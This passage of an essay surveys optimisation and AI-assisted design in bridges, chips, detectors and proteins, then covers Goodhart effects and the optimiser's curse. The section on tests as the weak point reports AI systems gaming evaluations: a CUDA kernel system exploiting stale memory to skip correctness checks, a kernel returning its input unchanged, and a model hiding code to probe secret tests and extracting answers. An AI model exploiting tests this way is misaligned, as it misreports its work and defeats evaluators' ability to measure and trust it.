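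This sketch alone cut the weight by 12.7% in their calculations, and adjusting the plate thickness raised the reduction to 28.4%. An earlier study tuned the conventional girder even more carefully and cut its weight by 13.8%. The new layout is therefore about 17% lighter than the best version of the old one. A lighter girder also needs thinner cables and smaller towers, so the whole bridge would use 13,000 tonnes less steel.

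Nobody has built this girder either. Baandrup and colleagues used five load cases in the search and left buckling, wind vibration and a full study of metal fatigue for later. They expect those checks to change little, but the 52-gram blade also looked excellent until someone considered buckling, and wind affects a lighter bridge more.

### AlphaChip

One section of a processor can contain millions of small logic cells and a few hundred large blocks called macros, which are mostly memories. Floorplanning means deciding where to put the macros. Long wires waste power and delay signals, and crowded wires may not fit. Google's paper *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a human baseline that took a production team several weeks of repeated attempts with commercial software.

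Their own system, later named AlphaChip, treats the task as a game. It starts with an empty grid and places one macro at a time. When all the macros are down, another program arranges the small cells around them and calculates a score, called the proxy cost, from wire length, cell density and wiring congestion. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, adjusting how it chooses moves to earn better scores. It receives a score only at the end of each game, so it learns little from each attempt. Google therefore has AlphaChip practise on blocks from earlier chips before it places new ones. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes addressing the same weakness by learning from experts' layouts.

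*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) reported that its method, now called AlphaChip, took under six hours to produce floorplans as good as or better than those of human engineers in power, performance and area. Google used ten of AlphaChip's layouts in one generation of its TPU chips, 15 in the next and 25 in the third, Trillium. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls these layouts superhuman. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, the wires were 3.2% shorter than in the human experts' layouts in the first of these generations and 6.2% shorter in Trillium. Although Google manufactured the chips, the comparison is between two drawings of each block, because nobody makes a second chip with the rejected layout.

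Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, disputes that AlphaChip was an advance. In *The False Dawn* (2023), he combined two other evaluations and concluded that AlphaChip lagged behind human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a search method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. To avoid getting stuck early, it also accepts some changes for the worse, but fewer as the search goes on. In the 2024 version, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov also objects that the *Nature* paper withheld crucial steps and most of the data needed to repeat the work.

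Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that one of the two evaluations was an unpublished paper that Markov had co-written, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. They said the other, by Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues in San Diego, had not pre-trained AlphaChip, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, stopped training too early, and tested on outdated types of chip. They added that *Nature* had investigated the complaints and upheld the paper, and that Google would be unlikely to harm a multi-billion-dollar chip project to defend an article. Goldie and Mirhoseini now have a commercial interest too, since they have founded a chip design company, as they explain in Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*.

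Goldie and colleagues also described a blind test from 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the remaining blocks tied. Software licences forbid publishing the details.

### What happened when the critics ran it again

The San Diego group then repeated its tests to take account of most of Google's objections. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023; version of November 2025) starts from the model that Google had trained on 20 TPU blocks, doubles the recommended amount of training and adds designs for a 7-nanometre process. The table gives the total length of the finished wiring for three open processor designs in that process, with AlphaChip's result set to 100, followed by the running times.

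| Design | AlphaChip | Simulated annealing | Commercial program | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 133 macros | 100 | 87 | 83 | 116 |
| BlackParrot, 220 macros | 100 | 82 | 69 | 73 |
| MemPool, 324 macros | 100 | 99 | 85 | 90 |
| Hours of running time | 36 to 113 | about 10 | 0.04 to 1.1 | under 12 |

AlphaChip beat the human experts only on the smallest design. Across nine combinations of design and manufacturing process, simulated annealing gave shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven and a better proxy cost in six, although AlphaChip often did better on timing. For one of the larger designs, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, simulated annealing about 900 and the commercial program fewer than three.

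Pre-training also helped AlphaChip less than Google had reported. Goldie and colleagues say that AlphaChip without pre-training needed 48 hours on Ariane to approach the results that a pre-trained version reached in six. Cheng and colleagues found that the two took about the same time on their versions of Ariane, although pre-trained runs succeeded on a larger design where runs without pre-training had failed.

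Their most serious finding is that, among good layouts, the evaluator's score, called the proxy cost, barely predicts whether signals will arrive on time. For 30 good layouts of Ariane, they compared the ranking by proxy cost with the ranking by each measure of the finished design. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and only 0.09 for total timing delays.

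The public evidence favours the critics. As of late 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful independent reproduction of the *Nature* results. Google could still be right about its own chips, because each TPU resembles the previous one and AlphaChip trains on blocks from earlier TPUs. Outsiders cannot check this without the private designs. Even by Google's figures, AlphaChip shortens the wiring by about 3% to 6%, which is useful in a chip made by the million but does not change the design much.

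The table also shows that a commercial placement program without modern AI used less wire than human experts on all three designs, and took minutes or about an hour. However, the experts' placements had smaller timing delays on two of the designs.

### Radio circuits made of pixels

Radio chips contain metal patterns that filter signals, combine them or pass them from one transistor to the next. At frequencies of tens of billions of cycles a second, the shape of the metal determines what it does to the signal. Designers normally start from familiar shapes such as spirals and straight lines, then adjust their dimensions.

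Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University reverses this process, an approach engineers call inverse design. The designer specifies the behaviour, and a program searches for a shape that produces it. The group divides the available area into a grid of pixels, each metal or empty, like the squares of the bracket. A full simulation of one pattern is slow, so the researchers simulate many patterns in advance and train a neural network to predict the behaviour of new ones. A search can then try a great many candidates in minutes. Engineers call such a fast substitute for a simulator a surrogate. They have applied surrogates mostly to antennas and filters, according to *Surrogate-Based EM Design of RF and Microwave Components*, a 2026 review.

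The Princeton patterns look like random blotches. Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them, but that they can work better than familiar designs. He has also said that the program makes mistakes that human designers have to correct. His group had amplifiers with such patterns manufactured and measured them. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* describes them as working between 30 and 120 gigahertz, an unusually wide range. It is hard to tell how much of this advantage comes from the strange shapes, because no team of experts has had the same specification, the same manufacturing process and plenty of time.

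### Chip design in 2026

Most of the improvements that Tom's Hardware lists save engineers time, and some improve the chip itself. Synopsys says that customers have sent more than 100 chips to be manufactured after using its optimisation program, with productivity more than three times higher and, in the best case, power consumption 25% lower. Markov, who remains sceptical of AlphaChip, says AI can now turn an engineer's written description of a power network into a formal one in a couple of hours, which used to take a couple of days.

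ArchAgent, a system that Berkeley researchers built on AlphaEvolve, designs rules for what a processor should discard from a full cache. In two days it found a rule that completed 5.3% more instructions per clock cycle than the best previous one on records of Google's workloads. On an older set of tests that researchers had already worked on heavily, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%. Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, says people still supplied the larger ideas and a lot of guidance.

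Borivoje Nikolić, also at Berkeley, expects AI to help when a company moves a design to a new manufacturing process. Engineers tend to assume that the old arrangement is still nearly the best, but a program can search without that assumption and might find a better arrangement that they would not have looked for.

### Gravitational-wave detectors

A gravitational wave is a ripple in space that stretches distances in one direction while shrinking them in another. The LIGO detectors in the United States measure this effect by splitting a laser beam, sending the halves down two arms four kilometres long, and comparing them when they return. Ten optical elements, such as mirrors, beam splitters and lasers, can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, not counting the choice of distances and mirror reflectivities.

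In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari made this space searchable with an idea much like the partly solid elements of topology optimisation. They set up a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors, with between 187 and 463 adjustable numbers. A mirror that lets all the light through has the same effect as no mirror, so a program can turn one arrangement into another by changing the numbers smoothly. The program follows gradients from thousands of starting points and regularly removes parts that make no difference.

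The search optimised sensitivity over a chosen range of frequencies and penalised laser power that would damage the optics. It evaluated designs with Finesse, a simulator that physicists had written for such detectors, and used about 1.5 million processor-hours. The designs barely improved for long periods, then jumped in performance when the program found a new strategy.

Krenn and colleagues set a demanding baseline by first optimising more than 50 settings of Voyager, a planned successor to today's LIGO, for each frequency range. The table gives the largest gain in sensitivity that a new arrangement achieved over this baseline in each range.

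| Target | Gain over Voyager as planned | Gain over optimised Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| All-purpose detector | 6.8 times | 4.2 times |
| Mergers of the earliest black holes | 9.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron star mergers | 9.0 times | 5.3 times |

For the earliest black holes, most of the improvement came from tuning the human design, and a new arrangement added only a factor of about two. Averaged over the whole range, the supernova design was 1.6 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager, and the neutron star design was 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector that reaches 4.1 times as far covers 4.1³ ≈ 69 times the volume of space, so it should detect about 69 times as many such events.

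These results all come from simulation, and the main search left out one important source of noise, the trembling of the mirror coatings caused by heat. When Krenn and colleagues calculated this effect for their simplified designs, they found it "unacceptably high" in those with very short paths between mirrors. They searched again with a minimum distance of 5 metres, which allows a wider beam that averages out more of the trembling. The all-purpose design still needs better coatings than exist now to deliver its full gain at low frequencies.

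The physicists did manage to understand several of the designs. Most of those they examined light each arm from the side with its own laser, so the all-purpose version needs two 36-watt lasers, whereas Voyager has one 152-watt laser. The supernova version passes the signal through a small cavity with 10-gram mirrors. The light moves these mirrors, which amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding only a little noise. Physicists already knew this effect from LIGO's usual layout, but had not used it in this way. But the simplified version of the neutron star design, which people can follow, is only half as sensitive as the original.

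### Proteins that stick to a target

Cells build proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid, so a short protein of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences. Researchers often want a binder, a protein that sticks to one chosen target. A binder that covers part of an allergen could keep the body from reacting to the allergen.

RFdiffusion, a generative model that Joseph Watson and colleagues at the University of Washington described in 2023, proposes new proteins. It was trained to restore known protein structures that the researchers had scrambled with random noise. To design a protein that binds a chosen target, it starts from pure noise next to the target and removes the noise in steps until the result looks like a protein that fits. A second program chooses amino acids likely to fold into that shape. A third, AlphaFold 2, predicts the shape from the amino acids alone, and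 the researchers discard any design whose predicted shape doesn't match the intended one. They then order DNA for the rest, make the proteins in bacteria, and measure whether they bind.

The share of designed proteins that bind their target has risen quickly. In 2022, researchers at the same university tested at least 15,000 designs for each target, and usually fewer than 1% worked. With RFdiffusion they tested fewer than 100 for each of five targets, and about 19% worked. In *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, Martin Pacesa and colleagues (2025) reported success rates from 10% to 100% depending on the target, with an average of 46%. BindCraft uses AlphaFold 2 to evaluate designs during the search. It uses the gradient of the predicted fit to adjust the amino acids, much as topology optimisation uses the gradient of stiffness to adjust the amount of metal in each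 part of a structure.

These results were measured in a laboratory, so they are stronger evidence than the simulated results for the wing or detector. They also show that better prediction can replace many physical tests, since finding a binder now takes testing a few dozen designs instead of tens of thousands. But a binder counts as a success if it sticks to its target in a laboratory instrument, which is far easier to achieve than a safe and effective medicine.

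### Designed enzymes

An enzyme's function is harder to achieve, because it must speed up a chemical reaction and then release the product. Biochemists measure its performance by turnover rate and catalytic efficiency. The turnover rate is how many molecules one enzyme can convert per second when material is plentiful. The catalytic efficiency, in M⁻¹s⁻¹, describes how well the enzyme works when material is scarce.

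A standard test of enzyme design is the Kemp elimination, a simple reaction that no natural enzyme is known to have evolved to catalyse. Dina Listov and colleagues (*Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes*, 2025) assembled new enzymes from fragments of natural protein structures and chose the amino acids by calculation. Their best initial design differs from every natural protein by more than 140 mutations. They then raised its efficiency about tenfold by changing one amino acid that the designers of all earlier versions had considered essential.

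| Enzyme | Efficiency (M⁻¹s⁻¹) | Turnover per second |
|---|---|---|
| Computer designs of 2008 | up to about 160 | up to about 0.3 |
| Listov and colleagues, best initial design | 12,700 | 2.8 |
| The same enzyme after one more change | over 100,000 | 30 |
| Earlier design after 17 rounds of laboratory evolution | about 230,000 | about 700 |
| Typical natural enzyme | about 100,000 | about 10 |
| Carbonic anhydrase, one of the fastest | about 100,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |

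Computer design has therefore reached the efficiency of a typical natural enzyme, at least for this reaction, but the best natural enzymes are still about a thousand times more efficient. Mutation and selection in the laboratory also produced enzymes with higher turnover than computer design did. The comparison with natural enzymes also favours the designed ones, because the Kemp elimination is an easy reaction, while many natural enzymes catalyse reactions that would hardly happen without them.

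Anna Lauko and colleagues (2025), in *Computational design of serine hydrolases*, attempted a reaction in several steps, which is closer to what nature does. Their designs reached an efficiency of 220,000 M⁻¹s⁻¹ on a test molecule that splits easily. X-ray measurements showed that the designs' shapes matched the plans to within the width of an atom.

### Where the gains were large

Ranking these results by percentage would be misleading. A detector can become four times as sensitive without breaking any law of physics, but a wing made of the same metal cannot lose three quarters of its weight and still carry the same aircraft. Even so, the largest improvements came where people had tried few kinds of design or had no good method of their own. The girder's basic layout had lasted since the 1950s, physicists had explored only a handful of detector layouts, and nobody can design a protein by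 hand. The gains were a few per cent for aircraft wings and chip floorplans, where every kilogram and every millimetre of wire had cost the makers money.

In all these cases people chose the objective and the design space, and that was often the cleverest part. Describing metal as partly solid, or mirrors as able to fade away, turned hopeless searches into feasible ones. With such a description, a thousand processors could do the rest. A superintelligence might gain more by finding similar descriptions for gearboxes or engines than by running the existing searches for longer. These cases don't show how many such descriptions remain to be found.

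Researchers could explain some of the unfamiliar designs. Baandrup and colleagues accounted for the curved panels, and Krenn and colleagues could trace most of their detectors' techniques to known physics. The Princeton patterns were hard to explain, but the group could make an amplifier and measure it. Building a bridge or a four-kilometre detector to test it is expensive, so engineers need to understand those designs well enough to notice what the simulator has left out.

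Which designs were built depended on whether they could be manufactured. A chip factory prints a random-looking pattern of metal for the same price as a neat one, provided that no line is too thin, and bacteria will make many unfamiliar proteins from the DNA they receive. Both can produce many different complicated shapes, but only in a narrow range of materials. There is no equivalent method for making steel or aluminium structures the size of a bridge or a wing. The girder had to be simplified before anyone could consider building it, and the wing, with a billion voxels of detail, has not been built.

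## What goes wrong when a search exploits errors in its score or simulation?

The airliner wing and the bridge girder exist only as calculations, so their reported savings are scores that nobody has checked on a real structure. Every evaluator makes errors, so the design with the highest score usually gets it partly by being good and partly by being overrated. A larger search finds better designs, but also designs that the evaluator overrates by more.

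### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to fall short of that estimate, even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose a company estimates the value of three projects that are all worth zero, and the errors in its estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen project falls short of its estimate by that much on average.

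The shortfall is smaller when the projects' true values differ, because luck then has less influence on the ranking. Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that an error in their 2006 simulation had led them to understate the shortfall. For projects whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is 0.54, not 0.22.

The same reasoning applies to a search through a million designs. Let true quality and measurement error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. A score is the sum of the two, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of a million draws from a bell curve lies about 4.86 standard deviations above the average, which gives

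best score = 4.86 × √2 ≈ 6.9

true quality of that design = 6.9 ÷ 2 ≈ 3.4

The second line divides by two because quality and error vary equally, so on average half of any high score comes from error. With a perfect evaluator, the best design's true quality would be 4.9. The table shows the results for larger and smaller errors.

| Standard deviation of the error | Best score among a million | Its true quality | True quality of the top scorer among a billion |
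|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

If the error has a standard deviation of 1, a search through a billion designs reaches only 4.3, which is worse than a search through a million with a perfect evaluator. Removing the error therefore improves the result more here than searching a thousand times as many designs. The noisy search would need about 190 billion designs to match the result of the error-free search.

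The search with the worst evaluator got the best score, 10.9, but produced the poorest of the four designs. Someone who saw only the scores would think this search had done best.

If the errors are random, the designer can reduce them by measuring each design several times. Measuring each of a million designs four times halves the error and raises the winner's true quality from 3.4 to 4.4. Measuring four million designs once each takes the same effort but raises it only to 3.6. Repetition doesn't help, however, when the evaluator leaves something out. The bending formula gives a stress of 130 MPa for the 52-gram blade every time an engineer applies it.

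Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge of how good such options usually are, which in this example means halving every score. This makes the designer's forecast unbiased, but the same design still comes top, and its true quality is still 3.4.

### When a few errors are enormous

Many simulators are slightly wrong about most designs and wildly wrong about a few strange ones that the programmers never considered, whereas errors that follow a bell curve are almost never very large.

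More search can make the result worse. Suppose that quality still follows a bell curve, but the share of designs with an error above x falls as x⁻³. Among a million designs, the largest error is then about 100, while the best true quality is only 4.9. The highest-scoring design is nearly always the one with the largest error, and its true quality averages about 0.04, barely above a random design's. A search through only a thousand designs would choose a better one, with a true quality of about 0.4, because the largest error among them is only about 10.

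In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result for errors that are independent of true quality. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than true quality does, demanding ever higher scores eventually returns average quality to its level without selection. If the errors have a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising.

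Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. The bracket is an example of the strong version, because below a certain thickness, every gram the search removes improves the score and makes the real bracket more likely to fold.

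This also shows why it is risky to assume that errors are independent of quality, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption and finds the strong version of the law when errors are heavy-tailed and quality is light-tailed.

A very high score is probably real if the quality of designs has a heavy tail and the errors in the score are small. For example, if a program might be made to run a thousand times faster and the timer is accurate, a large measured speedup is probably real, provided that something also checks whether the program gives the right answers.

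### Creatures, lenses and landing aircraft

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts from researchers whose programs found unintended ways to score well. Many of the programs were genetic algorithms with no understanding of the task.

In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped for legs or a snake-like motion, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because the objective was faulty and counted falling as movement. When he bred swimmers, he found faults in the physics as well. His program approximated movement in short time steps, and the errors built up when a body part twitched quickly, so some creatures swam by twitching, using energy that the errors had created.

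Robert Feldt had a similar problem in 1997 with a system for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. His search almost immediately produced nearly perfect results, even for heavy bombers. The controllers it found applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the program recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

Other programs exploited missing constraints. One program designed a lens system that outperformed the best published designs by a factor of two, but one of the lenses was more than 20 metres thick. An optical engineer would never have proposed such a lens, so nobody had thought to set a maximum thickness.

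Fixing the fault often works. After Sims corrected his simulator, he got creatures that moved realistically. It did not work for William Punch, who was working with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The first search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next search's result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

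These mistakes were easy to notice because the results were absurd, but a bridge that will crack from metal fatigue after twelve years looks like a good bridge.

### When the test itself is the weak point

A program can pass a test without doing its job, even though software is easier to evaluate than a bridge. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels for Nvidia's GPUs in the CUDA language. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks, and that some kernels were at least 50 times faster.

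Outsiders could not reproduce the speed-ups Sakana had claimed. Within days, Sakana admitted that its system had found a memory exploit that sometimes let it avoid the check for correct answers, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). *Kevin* (2025) describes what is probably the same flaw. The test ran PyTorch's version first and then let the new kernel reuse memory that still held the correct answer, so a kernel could skip part of the work and still pass. The fix was to run the new kernel first.

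Sakana's researchers then examined the problem themselves in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran an improved system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with loopholes. Some of the false speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times.

Newer models also exploited errors in their tests. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test used only positive numbers, so the kernel returned its input unchanged and appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch. The researchers added hidden tests with the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and these caught exploits on 11.6% of the problems.

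With stricter testing, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch's on average. Most of the fall came from correcting the baseline rather than from blocking exploits. The original test had left off a standard setting that lets PyTorch use the fastest part of the chip, and Zhang and colleagues switched it on. But each model made only five independent attempts at a problem, with the fastest correct one counted, and did not improve its kernels over repeated rounds as a system like K-Search does.

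METR encountered a more serious version of the problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up, and the measured time horizon depended on how the evaluators counted the cheating.

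| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The model's true ability could be above the 11.3-hour figure, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR also thinks the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so greater ability may not be the only reason for the high rate. But unlike a genetic algorithm, which finds loopholes by accident, GPT-5.6 Sol could work out how a test operated and exploit it. Engineers who rely on such a system to design parts need tests that it can't exploit even if it works out how they operate.

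### Designs that fit the test too well

A design can also score well without exploiting an error and still fail in use, because the test covered too few conditions. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a genetic algorithm to configure an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange with software, to tell a low tone from a high one. Thompson tested every candidate on the real chip, so there were no simulator errors to exploit.

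After a few thousand generations, the circuit worked almost perfectly. It used fewer than 40 of the 100 available cells and had no clock, the regular pulse that keeps the parts of most digital circuits in step. Five of the cells had no wired connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. The search had apparently used faint electrical effects that human designers try to suppress.

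This is good evidence that unfamiliar designs can get more out of the same hardware. But the circuit worked less well in another part of the same chip, and it was reliable only over a range of about 10 °C, roughly the temperatures at which it had evolved. Thompson and Paul Layzell later evolved more robust circuits by testing each candidate on several chips at different temperatures and voltages.

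Jean Carlson and John Doyle argued in 1999 that this kind of fragility is a general result of optimisation. Under their theory, highly optimised tolerance, a system designed to cope efficiently with expected disturbances becomes more vulnerable to unexpected ones. Their main example is a forest that a manager divides with firebreaks. She gets the most timber by placing many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. If sparks begin to fall where there are few firebreaks, a single fire can burn a huge area.

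Suppose an engineer has one unit of material to protect a machine against two hazards, A and B. The damage from either hazard is 1 divided by the amount of material she uses to protect against it. She expects A to cause 99% of accidents.

| Material against A and B | Average damage if A causes 99% of accidents | Average damage if each causes half |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 91% and 9% | 1.2 | 6.1 |
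| 75% and 25% | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The best division of the material for the expected accidents is 91% to 9%. Compared with an equal division, it cuts the average damage by 40%, but triples the damage if the designer's forecast is wrong. A hazard missing from her list would get no protection. A less thorough designer might have split the material evenly, and the design might have survived by luck.

### What a careful designer could do

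A superintelligence would probably avoid most of the absurd cases, because it would have read about the 20-metre lens and would not mistake a bug like that for a discovery. If it needed a machine to work, it would also have no reason to deceive itself, unlike a model that people reward for passing a test. It could still fall victim to the optimiser's curse, which requires only errors that the designer can't see, not bad intentions or stupidity.

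In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that an isolated AI could find those errors. He expects that an AI improving itself against benchmarks inside a data centre would only appear to approach superintelligence, because it couldn't distinguish higher scores from greater ability. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software repairs that automatic graders accept on one popular benchmark. But his best examples concern politics and markets, where the missing information is what people will want. Engineers already know most of the physical laws that govern a gearbox, and those laws don't depend on anyone's preferences. His objection is stronger for quantities nobody has measured, such as how fast a new alloy corrodes.

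Engineers usually protect themselves by making parts stronger than the calculation requires. This works when the calculation covers the right kind of failure but gets the amount wrong. By the standard formula for a thin blade, the 52-gram bracket buckles, folding sideways, at about 274 newtons, little more than half its load. If the engineer doubles the safety margin against bending and keeps the blade 2 mm wide, it has to be 64 mm deep. It then weighs 69 grams and buckles at about 365 newtons, so it still fails. An engineer who knew about buckling could make the blade 3 mm wide and 37 mm deep. It would then weigh 60 grams, 9 less than the blade with the doubled margin, and carry the load without buckling until about 710 newtons.

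A margin against a wrong forecast can sacrifice less performance. In the hazard example, dividing the material 75% to 25% adds about 13% to the expected damage but more than halves the damage if both hazards prove equally common. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest another such margin, a device that works whichever of ten guesses is true. It has to carry parts or material for the nine guesses that turn out to be false.

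A designer can average the scores of several simulators, ideally written by different people using different methods. The table again uses the example of a million designs with an error of 1.

| Evaluator | True quality of the chosen design |
|---|---|
| One simulator | 3.4 |
| Ten simulators, errors correlated at 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Ten simulators, independent errors | 4.6 |
| One simulator, then accurate tests of its top 100 | 4.6 |
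| Perfect evaluator | 4.9 |

Ten independent simulators remove most of the loss but need ten times as much computation. If the simulators partly share their errors, the gain is much smaller, and even an unlimited number of simulators would reach only 4.0. Simulators often do share errors, because their developers read the same textbooks and fit them to the same measurements.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, give an example from outside engineering. They created artificial data about refugees in which no way of assigning people to cities could produce higher employment than random assignment. Standard methods still predicted gains of about 60%. The models were accurate on past data, but an optimiser looks for unusual choices, where past data are least informative. They also show that checking the result with a second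 model, trained on separate data, does not reliably remove the bias. Of 55 published studies they examined, 53 relied on a model to evaluate the choices it had helped to make. The neural networks that replace slow simulators in engineering can lead to the same error.

**Tests where the models disagree.** Where simulators disagree, at least one must be wrong, so a test there is especially informative. Accurately testing even a simple shortlist helps a great deal, and 100 designs out of a million are enough to bring the result to 4.6, as the table shows. But if the errors have the heavy tail described earlier, the shortlist consists almost entirely of designs that the simulator has badly overrated. Testing 100 of them then gives about 2.6, hardly better than testing 100 random designs. Tests guided by disagreement also miss any effect that every simulator leaves out, as would happen with the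 blade if they all ignored buckling.

**Distrust of strange designs.** The designer can also reduce each score according to its uncertainty. Suppose a conventional design scores 3 with an error of 0.5, and a very unfamiliar one scores 5 with an error of 2. If true quality varies as before, the designer should expect 3 ÷ (1 + 0.5²) = 2.4 from the first and 5 ÷ (1 + 2²) = 1 from the second. She should choose the conventional one, although its score is much lower. This rule avoids many failures, but it also rejects some excellent designs, most often among the unfamiliar machines from which advocates expect the largest gains. A superintelligence could safely trust such designs only if it predicted their behaviour much more accurately than people can, or built enough of them to learn how well they work.

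## How much physical testing would a far more capable designer need?

A designer who cannot fully trust her simulator has to build and measure some of her designs, and thinking faster does not speed up a fatigue test or cell growth. Better simulation would reduce the number of tests, but how much depends on the computing needed for an accurate answer and on what the designer knows about the particular object.

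### The cost of an accurate calculation

Physicists know the laws that govern ordinary materials. In principle, the Schrödinger equation determines how strong a solid is, what colour it has and how well it conducts electricity, but nobody can solve it exactly for more than a few electrons. Every electron repels all the others, so a program cannot treat them separately. Suppose a program divides space into 10 points in each of three directions. One electron then has 1,000 possible positions, and N electrons have 1,000ᴺ possible arrangements, each of which needs its own number. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons and need 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each extra electron multiplies the count by 1,000, so a computer 10,000 times as powerful could handle only one more.

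Physicists therefore approximate. One computational physicist, who doubts that an AI could plan a takeover without experiments, uses the band gap to show what accuracy costs. The band gap is a range of energies that no electron in a material can have, and its width determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. A cheap way to calculate it, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons near each point as part of a uniform cloud, and its cost grows as N³. A more accurate method called GW accounts for the way surrounding electrons weaken the force between any two of them, and its cost grows as N⁴. He supposes that a 128-core computer needs one minute for an LDA calculation with 100 electrons, and that the two methods differ only in these exponents:

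LDA time = (N/100)³ minutes

GW time = 100 × (N/100)⁴ minutes

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 16 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

Real programs have other constant factors, so the times are only illustrative, but computing time does grow this way with the number of electrons. In the same time, a computer 10,000 times faster could handle 22 times as many electrons with LDA and 10 times as many with GW. A one-kilogram nickel turbine blade contains about 3 × 10²⁶ electrons, so engineers would still have to calculate tiny samples and infer the rest.

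LDA often gives half the true band gap or less. GW, the slower method, is not exact either. When Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues compared it with measurements in 2006, its most thorough version was still off by about 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. No practical method could guarantee an error below 1% for an unmeasured material. Rough calculations can still save many tests, because they only have to be accurate enough to keep the good candidates on the shortlist.

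### Learned approximations

LDA belongs to a family of methods called density functional theory, which replaces the positions of all the electrons with their density at each point in space. The theory would be exact if anyone knew one missing term, the exchange–correlation functional, which covers the quantum effects between electrons. *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026) describes this term as the main uncontrolled approximation in such simulations. A bigger computer does not reduce the error from approximating it. Until recently, better approximations usually made the calculation slower, and the most accurate ones in wide use, known as hybrids, need computing time that grows as N⁴, where N is the size of the system.

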